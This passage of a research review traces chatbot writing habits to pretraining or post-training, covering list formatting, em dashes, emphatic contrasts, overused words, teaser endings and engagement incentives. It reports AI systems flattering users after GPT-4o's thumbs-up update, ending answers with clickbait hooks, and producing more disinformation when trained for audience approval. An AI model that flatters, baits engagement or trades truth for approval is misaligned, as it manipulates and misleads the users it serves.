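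Nieth and colleagues observe that the tuned Qwen and Apertus models are consistently among the closest to human writing, even though Qwen learned partly from synthetic text and larger models' outputs and Apertus, a fully open model, did not. Synthetic text therefore need not make a model's grammar less human. They suggest that more instruction tuning may, because Apertus was tuned on about 4 million examples and Llama 3.3 on more than 10 million, and Apertus was closer than Llama to the human texts in four of the five registers. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the two models also differed in pretraining.

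### The direction of the drift

Platform writing leans towards the involved end of Biber's first dimension. Nickl and colleagues found that pronouns and wh-words are characteristic of Upworthy's headlines. Clickbait also uses emphatic words and short sentences built on "is". Tuned models have mostly moved the other way, towards nouns, long words and explicit reference. They also tend to be less persuasive than people in the available evidence, but that evidence is too limited to show that post-training is the reason.

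Tuned models therefore generally write less like platforms than base models do, and their style is closer to the instructions in a corporate annual report than to a viral post. This makes it unlikely that they write like the engagement-driven part of the web overall. Post-training could still have strengthened a particular habit, because one staged contrast or teaser at the end of a dense, noun-heavy answer would barely change the answer's position on any of these scales.

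## Lists, formatting and emphatic contrast

Biber's scales do not count lists, bold type or emphatic contrasts. Researchers who count them directly have learned a good deal about what raters reward, but much less about where these features in model output first came from.

### Two kinds of list

The items in a web listicle need only share a topic. Few readers would mind if the article about what your dentist notices dropped three of its 11 items or ran them in reverse. Unlike a listicle, a chatbot's bulleted answer usually has no title or announced count. An assistant asked why a loaf didn't rise might write an introductory sentence and then four bullets, each opening with a cause in bold: old yeast, a cold kitchen, too much salt, too little time. These bullets are parts of a single answer, so they resemble a manual's troubleshooting page more than the dentist article.

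Chatbot lists also differ from BuzzFeed's in notation. Chatbots use Markdown, a system from 2004 that marks headings, bullets and bold type with ordinary characters such as hash signs, hyphens and asterisks, while BuzzFeed's pages use HTML. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) points out that GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit all adopted Markdown. Software documentation and technical answers are therefore a more likely source of the notation than BuzzFeed. But extraction software removes most HTML before training, so a base model could still have learned something about lists from listicles.

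To show that chatbots learned to write lists from listicles, researchers would have to find features in chatbots' lists that listicles have and manuals lack, such as an announced count, a teasing title or items in no particular order. No published study appears to have made this comparison. Listicles make up about 3% of the text left after quality filtering, so models could have learned the format from them, but also from recipes and installation guides. Most of the research is about whether raters reward lists once a model can write them.

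### What raters and reward models favour

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in several large datasets. One held 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers to the same request. In that dataset, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Users also tended to prefer answers with lists and bold type. GPT-4, which judged the answers in other datasets, usually favoured these features more strongly than people did.

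Votes like these can't separate format from content, because an answer with a list may also be a better answer. The team therefore took answers that contained a feature, removed only that feature, and had models judge the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the list 76% of the time and the one with bold type 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Six open models that score or compare answers chose the list version between 50% and 94% of the time, and five of the six favoured bold type.

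A reward model, which learns to imitate raters' choices, can learn to prefer lists from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues deleted every example containing lists from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added at most about 500 pairs in which the list version won, or 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. They then used several reward models to tune a version of Llama 3 that already wrote many lists. Every resulting model used lists and bold type more often, even the one tuned with the reward model whose data contained no lists. Preference tuning can evidently increase list use without changing the pretraining text.

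*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models exaggerate people's preferences for five features, including list structure. The researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each as a list, then rewrite the list as prose, so that both versions had passed through the same model. The preference models chose the list 89.5% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, and they mostly preferred the lists too. The reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any of the five features. When the researchers retrained reward models to discount lists, agreement with people got slightly worse.

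However, the questions suited lists. All were single sentences, such as a request for the health benefits of exercise, and people may not want a bulleted answer to a question about grief. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that a preference for structure could lead to "a potential overuse of listicles", including where an argument needs prose.

In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, annotators choosing between an answer with a list and one without took the list 65.5% of the time. Under the usual model of ratings, the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, here ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64. The reweighting formula divides this reward difference by β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1 in one of their tuning methods. The result is 6.4 units, more than twice the 2.8 units needed to raise lists from 12% to 70%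 of answers in the kitchen example. The calculation assumes that the list alone explains the annotators' choices, so the real effect could be much smaller, but it doesn't require raters to be unusually fond of listicles.

The evidence on length is less consistent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. That gap is under 2%, compared with 20% in the Chatbot Arena votes.

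Developers can try to correct a reward model's bias toward formatting. In tests reported in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), deleting the biased examples removed only part of the bias and made the reward model substantially worse at judging answers in general. Two methods that changed how the model learned brought its choices close to an even split. The problem persists, since *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) presents another correction, covering length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

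Some leaderboards now estimate how much format or length contributes to winning and adjust their rankings for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite style control on Chatbot Arena and a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers. These corrections give developers less reason to add bullets to climb a leaderboard, but they don't change the votes, so a developer who trains on uncorrected votes will still reward lists.

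### Markdown and em dashes

Freeburg, an independent researcher, proposes that the formatting originates earlier, in pretraining. Markdown text uses hyphens and rows of hyphens to mark boundaries between items and sections, so a model that learns from a great deal of it may come to treat dashes as marking where one idea meets the next. In this account, post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. When a user asks for plain prose, headings and bullets disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation.

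To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, Freeburg had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write about ten everyday topics, at roughly 1,000 words each. In this family, post-training reduced both Markdown and em dashes. The base model produced 28 Markdown features (headings, bullets, bold type and numbered items) and 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the tuned model produced 5 Markdown features and no em dashes.

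The totals of 28 and 5 are for ten essays, or about 3.4 and 0.5 per 1,000 words. In another of Freeburg's experiments, the same tuned model wrote the same kind of essay with 1.9 Markdown features per 1,000 words, more than three times the 0.5 found here. The difference may be because one run used a compressed copy of the model on a local computer and the other used an online service, but it is large enough to make the comparison with the base model fragile. The base model's em dash rate is based on four dashes, which could all have come from one essay. The tuned model's rate of zero is more reliable, because Meta's two tuned models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 further words.

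The drop in Markdown also seems to conflict with the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which a tuned Llama model already wrote many lists. The prompts probably explain much of this. Freeburg asked for essays, while Zhang and colleagues used a broad set of assistant requests, and a tuned model may have learned to use bullets only for requests of that kind.

Other tuned models use em dashes very differently. Freeburg gave four of them the same topics under three sets of instructions. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

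| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The middle row is weak evidence for the proposal because em dashes aren't part of Markdown, so using them doesn't violate an instruction to avoid Markdown. The last row is more informative, since GPT-4.1 kept a third of its em dashes after an explicit request to use none, which shows that the habit can override an instruction. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, hardly used them even without that request. Freeburg also cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

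A rate of 11.51 em dashes per 1,000 words is excessive compared with some writers but not others. Eight published essays averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. The base Llama model's rate of 0.49 is near the bottom of that range, so it is hard to argue that pretraining gave it an unusual tendency to use em dashes.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from these measurements to the training data, because Freeburg counted no dashes in any corpus. The account could also fit almost any result, since a high rate can mean that post-training strengthened the tendency and a low rate can mean that post-training suppressed it. Freeburg acknowledges this and suggests a better test, using a model whose training corpus contains very little Markdown. Models may instead have picked up em dashes from nineteenth-century books, which are full of them, or raters may think em dashes make writing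 sound educated. If Freeburg is right, the habit would come mostly from documentation and technical forums rather than from clickbait.

### Counting "not X but Y"

Emphatic contrast is more closely linked to platform writing. In classical rhetoric, epanorthosis means going back on what one has just said to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counts three forms of an emphatic version: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and a two-sentence form, as in "This is not a saucepan. It is a revolution."

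Boggia had three sizes of Anthropic's Claude write short texts in eight registers, using prompts that didn't mention any rhetorical figure, and compared seven of the registers with human texts. For each register, the Epanorthosis Index is the model's rate divided by the human rate:

index = constructions per 10,000 words by models / constructions per 10,000 words by people

An index of 1 means the models use the construction as often as people do in the same register. In oratory, the index is 33.5 / 14.9, or about 2.2.

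| Register | People | Claude models | Index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Promotional | no baseline | 26.4 | | |

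The models overused the construction in speeches, underused it in informal answers, and came close to the human rate in journalism. The informal answers matter most for default use because they are the closest of the three to everyday chat, and in them the models used the construction about a sixth as often as people did.

Boggia describes the differences in oratory and informal answers as suggestive, and reports the p-values uncorrected. To get each p-value, Boggia shuffled the labels "human" and "model" among the text samples 5,000 times and counted how often chance produced a difference as large as the observed one. With seven tests, there is about a 30% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 even if no real difference exists. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and those for oratory and informal answers are both well above that.

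The samples are small as well. The models' informal answers filled 21 windows of a few hundred words each. If the windows averaged 350 words, a rate of 1.3 per 10,000 words corresponds to a single construction. The human speeches include addresses by Jefferson and Lincoln, and the human argument is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, so some of the differences may be due to when the texts were written.

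Counting errors could change these results more than anything discussed above. Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector by hand and found that 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" often appear together without correcting anything. Nobody has validated the English version. If its errors were similar, the genuine rates in oratory would be about 27 for models and 2.5 for people, a ratio of roughly 11 to 1. In informal answers, the rates would be about 1.1 and 1.4, and most of the models' apparent underuse would disappear. In journalism, models and people would no longer have similar rates. The English detector may well be more accurate on human text, but until someone checks it, the index could be wrong in either direction.

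All three models also come from one company and share its post-training. The smallest, Haiku, used the construction in speeches about as often as people did, while Sonnet and Opus used it two to three times as often. Models from other developers could show a different pattern.

The most important number for inheritance is the models' rate in promotional text, 26.4 constructions per 10,000 words, but Boggia had no public-domain promotional writing by people to compare it with. Boggia suggests that models learned the construction from sales copy, motivational posts and landing pages, and calls this "a plausible pressure rather than a measured one". Boggia thinks preference tuning probably matters more, but the study includes no base model to show how the Claude models wrote before that tuning.

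*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger industry study, which compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 that nine recent models wrote on matching topics. The study counted a broader family of phrases, including "not just", "does not" and "rather than", and found that GPT-6 Astra used them about 12 times as often as people. A model that reproduced the average web article would use them about as often as people do. The models could still have learned the pattern from a small, emphatic part of the web, but something must have greatly increased that part's influence.

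### The same contrast in base models

Researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities have made the comparison with base models in Mandarin, where *bushi X, ershi Y* means "not X, but Y". *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in 5,285 answers from five commercial models as in a collection of human answers, essays and dialogues. The exact multiples are uncertain because the human texts responded to different prompts and contained only 38 examples.

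They then gave the same prompts to 12 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. In all five families, the construction was more common after instruction tuning than in the base model. Its frequency rose again after preference tuning in the two families where that stage was available. Ten of the 12 versions still used it less often than people did. The very high rates appeared only in the commercial models, whose base versions outsiders can't test. The comparison is also observational, as Peng and colleagues note, and doesn't identify which training examples caused the rise.

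Raters' choices are consistent with this. In two public sets of preference data, the answers raters chose were 15% and 27% more likely to contain the construction than the ones they rejected. Peng and colleagues also reordered sentences from "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which keeps the meaning. Three of five reward models usually scored the original higher, even where the contrast served no purpose, but one gave the reordered version higher scores.

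A "not X but Y" contrast is useful when it corrects a real misunderstanding, as when someone who has just replaced the yeast is told, "The fault is not the yeast but the oven." Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 307 uses by whether the context gave any reason to reject X, and then audited the labels. Only four uses were wrong, but 53% were unnecessary, compared with 33% of 33 human uses. One answer stated that Lionel Messi's World Cup title mattered not because he had finally won, but because of his two decades of sacrifice, although nobody had suggested otherwise. A model used as a judge rated the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately."

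Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest how such a taste could become a nuisance. They counted "rather than" in computational linguistics papers and found about seven times as many uses per 1,000 words in 2026 as in 2019. Papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts used it even more often. Two of the researchers, who didn't know where each sentence came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of those from 2019. Yet raters and open reward models favoured the phrase, and models used it more when told to be honest. The researchers conjecture that a rater who compares two short answers gives credit for a single careful-sounding contrast. Such a rater doesn't see the phrase repeated dozens of times in one document.

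### Whether overused words come from pretraining or from raters

Boggia's case for preference tuning draws on research about single words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delves", "showcasing" and "boasts", that had suddenly become common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT used more often than scientists did. ChatGPT also used these words far more often than they appeared in samples of scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, so the researchers found no evidence that it was copying the frequencies in its training data. They didn't check advertising, where "boasts" and "showcasing" might be common.

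Their evidence on human feedback was mixed. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones to a tuned Llama 2 model and slightly less predictable to the base model, which suggests that the preference arose after pretraining. But when participants chose between abstracts with and without the words, they showed no significant preference overall, and they disliked abstracts that began with a form of "delve".

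The follow-up is more favourable to the theory. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continued 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the tuned version. The researchers then asked participants to choose between abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that had increased and one with few. They recruited participants mainly in Africa, to resemble the people who often do this work for AI companies. Across 4,039 ratings, participants chose the abstracts with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

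That preference is statistically clear but small. Converted in the same way as the preference for lists, it is a reward difference of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, it would multiply the odds by about 2.6, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. A lower β or a reward model that overestimated the preference could explain some of the difference. But participants chose abstracts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, so they apparently disliked the word that increased most, perhaps because they had begun to associate it with chatbots.

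Instruction tuning may also cause models to overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward set it aside because nobody had shown that it does, but a newer result weakens their reason for doing so. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times at each training stage. The base model never answered "serendipity", a common answer from many tuned models. After instruction tuning, it gave that answer 14% of the time. The share fell to 7% after preference tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples.

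## Hooks, teaser endings and training on user approval

By early March 2026, ChatGPT users were sharing answers that ended like clickbait. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected several from Reddit. An answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without saying what it was. Another offered "a foolproof method that all the fashion photographers use".

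These teasers are closing hooks. An ordinary offer of help, such as "I can convert the recipe to grams", states exactly what the user would get by replying. The wolf cut ending omits this and implies that the answer was incomplete, since a mistake that can ruin the haircut should have been explained there.

Complaints that chatbots prod users to keep talking are older. In May 2025, Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns* relayed Kevin Systrom's criticism that AI companies pestered people with follow-up questions. Grosser's *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking* describes a pattern that Grosser and Søren Pold identified, in which ChatGPT affirms the user and then nudges them to go on.

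### What OpenAI changed and what it disclosed

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, on 3 March 2026. In the launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised fewer refusals and a less "cringe" tone, and said the changes reflected user feedback. The post includes sample answers from the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. Apart from two poems, all six answers end by inviting another message.

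One of the new model's endings is close to a teaser. After naming the winter's biggest baseball signing, GPT-5.3 offered to explain "why this offseason felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". OpenAI presented this answer as the better of the two. Whoever chose the examples apparently either missed the ending or saw nothing wrong with it.

The correction came 13 days later, on 16 March. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*, OpenAI said in its release notes that the update would improve the tone of follow-ups and reduce teaser phrasing such as "if you want", "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three ...". The second is a stock clickbait phrase, and the third announces a number of items, as a listicle title does. "If you want" is much milder and introduces many ordinary offers.

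OpenAI acknowledged the habit and identified its typical wording. It does not appear to have published how often the endings occurred, what caused them, or whether the fix involved retraining the model or only changing its instructions. MediaCat attributes the teasers to a wish for more engagement, since relatively few people who use ChatGPT do so often or for long. That gives the company a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone trained the model to write teasers.

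OpenAI has been much more open about another verbal habit. Its *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the words were especially common for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the words and found that one reward signal scored the outputs with them higher. The habit then spread beyond that personality. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and its instruction-tuning data contained many examples of the words. OpenAI could presumably make the same comparison for teasers, because it has the training records.

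### Web text, rewards and hidden instructions

Training data is an obvious possible source of teaser endings, because "you'll never believe" was a headline formula long before ChatGPT existed. A model trained on many such headlines can reproduce the formula wherever a closing line seems to fit.

The rival explanation is that post-training rewarded teasers. Whether it did depends on what the developer rewarded. A reward for replies would favour teasers almost automatically, because the user has to write back to get the missing tip. A reward for thumbs-ups might not, because users give them to approve of an answer and may find a teaser irritating.

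There is also a third possibility, the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation and that users normally don't see. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Web text | Reward in post-training | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model continues an advice answer | Teasers already common | Teasers rare | Teasers rare |
| Successive versions | Little change while the corpus stays similar | Sudden change when the reward changes | Several models change at once |
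| Tuned model trained without user feedback | Teasers still appear | Few teasers | Depends on the instructions |
| Same model without its system prompt | No change | No change | Teasers disappear |

Real results could be less clear than this, since post-training can suppress an inherited habit. A chatbot's teasers could also pass to later models through synthetic data or web text, a route that Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes. A teaser that persists across versions may therefore not have come from human clickbait each time.

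No published study appears to have run the first test on teasers. The small model that wrote "What if I told you" under a Reddit address shows that a model can learn to write a hook from pretraining alone, but not how often a base model would end advice with one.

The third test is hard for outsiders because developers combine many kinds of data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a document on the training and safety of a later model, lists public web text alongside material that users and human trainers provide or generate, so both suspected sources contributed to the same model.

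In *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, an incoming employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research asked GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times without a system prompt. The question often drew teasers on ChatGPT's website, but none of the 450 answers contained one. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also produced no teasers in 864 answers to more varied requests.

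The timing also suggests a change of instructions. Teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at about the same time. The author could still get a teaser with the rake question on 16 March but not on 17 March, and by then the other models seemed to have stopped too. A developer can much more easily edit the instructions for several models overnight than retrain the models.

With zero out of 450, the true rate for the rake question under those conditions was probably below 0.7%. The upper limit for GPT-5.3 on the varied requests is higher, about 2.4%, because it supplied only 126 of the 864 answers. The results also depend on how one distinguishes a teaser from an offer. GPT-5-mini, which judged the answers, classified three as engagement bait, but the author read them and rejected those classifications. The baseball ending in OpenAI's launch post would be another borderline case.

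A more decisive experiment would restore ChatGPT's system prompt from early March and check whether the teasers came back. Even if they did, the instructions would explain only part of the behaviour. OpenAI is very unlikely to have written "you'll never believe" into a system prompt. More likely, an instruction encouraged the models to suggest a next step, and they supplied the wording. The author accepts that training may have made the habit easy to trigger. The models could then have inherited the wording from web text even if the instructions determined how often it appeared.

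### How user ratings changed GPT-4o

The best-documented case of user approval changing a chatbot's manner is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

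OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and system prompts. A copy on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), includes the admission that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's second, more specific explanation, which said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

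Under the reweighting formula, a signal that favoured flattery would produce more of it. Pretraining text probably doesn't explain such a sudden change, because these updates start from an already pretrained base model, according to OpenAI as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The company, quoted by Willison, said the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. It then changed the system prompt as a temporary fix while it restored the old version, so it had already used instructions to correct a chatbot's manner a year before the teasers.

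OpenAI changed several things in the update and has not published a comparison that isolates the thumbs signal. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. Flattery is also a different habit from a hook. People may enjoy praise but dislike teasers, in which case training on thumbs-up ratings would make teasers less common.

Engagement can influence a model even if nobody uses it as a training reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial chat models whose developers test each update by randomly assigning some users to the updated model and others to the current one. They judge the update mainly by its percentage gains in engagement breadth (whether a user engages at all during a period) and depth (how much those who engage use the product). If two versions were equally helpful but one ended its answers with teasers that got more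 people to write "yes, tell me", that version would probably score higher on depth. A developer who kept the higher-scoring version would then keep the teasers too. The *CharacterFlywheel* developers also check for formulaic and preachy answers, so engagement isn't their only criterion.

A reward for long conversations may favour other behaviours more than teasers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a regression to predict how many messages remain in a conversation from the current message's content, controlling for its position. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience, or ascribed grand significance to something, also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations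 among people whose use was often extreme, and someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to prompt such messages.

### Training models to please a simulated audience

Unlike OpenAI's account, a controlled experiment can isolate the effect of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small tuned models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each setting had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

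For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personas, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. In the first training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred, together with the reasoning that preceded it. The second method also trained the model to predict the comments, by minimising this loss:

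loss = −log p(preferred message | source text) − Σᵢ log p(comment i | source text, both messages)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a text, and the sum covers all 20 comments. Lowering the loss raises the probability of both the winning message and the audience's reasons for choosing it.

Training usually made the models' writing more appealing to the audience. When El and Zou compared each trained model with its original version, the audience chose the trained Qwen's social media posts up to 57.5% of the time and the trained Llama's sales pitches up to 56.3% of the time. Qwen barely improved at sales, where the audience chose the trained version's pitches 50.1% of the time under one training method and 50.5% under the other.

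GPT-4o also checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each kind.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen, choices | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama before | Llama, choices | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
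| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The most striking increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 188.6%, from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source article said at least 78. A campaign statement originally called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", but a later version attacked the "radical progressive left".

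Llama's posts, by contrast, contained less disinformation after training, although they won more often. In sales, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57% under the first method with almost no gain in approval, but that is a rise from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of the checks, which reduces errors in judging but does not show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

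El and Zou's abstract also pairs some figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on choices alone and the second from Llama trained on choices and comments. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures come from a single model.

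Simulated audiences make this kind of experiment cheap and repeatable. They also let a researcher start from a fixed model, so any change in its writing must have arisen after pretraining. They are a less reliable guide to what real people would reward. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience in both training and testing, so a model could have won by learning to produce the responses GPT-4o mini tends to favor.

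El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. Real participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulation's 55.9% for the same model. This is good evidence that the simulation worked for sales, at least for what people say would make them more likely to buy. They report no such comparison for campaign statements or social media posts.

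The simulated people also had to choose one of two messages. They could not scroll past both, get tired of a formula or come back the next day. They saw the messages without the source text, so they had little chance of catching a changed death toll, though the same is true of most people reading a post.

The main limitation for teasers is that the exchange ended once the audience had chosen. A teaser succeeds when the reader sends another message, and this audience could not send one. El and Zou also did not count hooks. Their experiment shows that training on approval can make some kinds of misleading or populist writing more common, but it does not show whether such training produces hooks like "you'll never believe".

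### How often models use teasers and follow-up offers

No published study appears to have measured how often ChatGPT ended its answers with teasers before and after 16 March 2026, or tracked them across its versions. When OpenAI made *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) the default model in May, it again promised an improvement without giving a relevant figure. Thurrott's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out New GPT-5.5 Instant Model and Memory Sources* quotes the release notes as saying it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions".

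In the test without a system prompt, Gemini 3 Flash made ordinary offers of further help in 6% of its answers, GPT-5.3 and three Claude models did so in 16% to 19%, and two small versions of GPT-5.4 did so in 57% and 71%. Some samples were small, including only 33 answers from Claude Opus 4.6, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. Models can therefore offer further help by default, without any hidden instruction, even when they don't use teasers by default.

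*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) gives a much lower figure, with follow-up offers in 4.31% of GPT-5.4's answers to 383 different prompts about purchases. That study searched for phrases from a list it describes as incomplete, whereas the other test had a language model judge each answer. The models and prompts also differed. The percentage of answers that contain offers means little without knowing how the offers were counted.

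The widest comparison, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested 26 models on messages based on real ChatGPT conversations, mostly casual chat, and checked the answers for nine undesirable social behaviours. One of these, engagement hooks, covers any tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages a return visit beyond what the user asked for. Besides cliffhangers, this includes excessive warmth and reminders that the chatbot is always available.

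Hooks were less frequent than three other problems. Models failed to disclose that they were AI in 63% of the relevant checks, presented themselves as a substitute for human relationships in 63%, and flattered users in 54%. These rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had already caused at least one of several older models to misbehave.

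Across all nine behaviours, xAI's models went from the highest violation rate to the lowest in 19 months, from 67.3% for Grok 3 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models changed little between February and September 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%. The test messages had been public for months before Grok 4.7 came out, so xAI could have trained on them, but Grok 4.7 also did best on 229 longer conversations that the researchers had kept private. The web is unlikely to have changed enough in 19 months to explain the fall in xAI's rate, which suggests that the developer's choices were responsible. However, the overall rate doesn't show how much of the improvement involved hooks.

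## Outrage framing and negative emotion

No published study appears to have counted how often language models use outrage framing. Researchers have instead measured toxicity, emotion, sentiment and political slant, each of which can appear without outrage framing.

| Sentence | Outrage framing | Toxicity | Negative sentiment | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council sold your children's playground, and the developers are laughing at you." | Yes | Little | Yes | Unclear |
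| "Shut up, you moron." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The flood destroyed forty homes, and two people are still missing." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Lower taxes would let families keep more of what they earn." | No | No | No | Yes |

A common definition of a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave a discussion. The playground sentence contains no abuse, so a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score. Sentiment tools rate text from negative to positive, so they don't separate anger from grief or fear. Emotion classifiers come closer to detecting outrage because they label anger separately, but they don't check whether the text blames anyone.

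Slant and anger can also vary separately. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) labels news articles about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza for political leaning and for emotion. In one set of articles, anger and fear were slightly more common in left- and right-leaning articles than in centrist ones, but fear was the most common emotion in all three groups.

### Emotion in news and social media posts

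An early comparison of emotion in human and machine-written news used only base models: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of the first Llama. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) collected 13,371 New York Times articles published after the models' release. They gave each model the headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph, and had it write the rest. A classifier labelled each paragraph as neutral or as showing one of six emotions.

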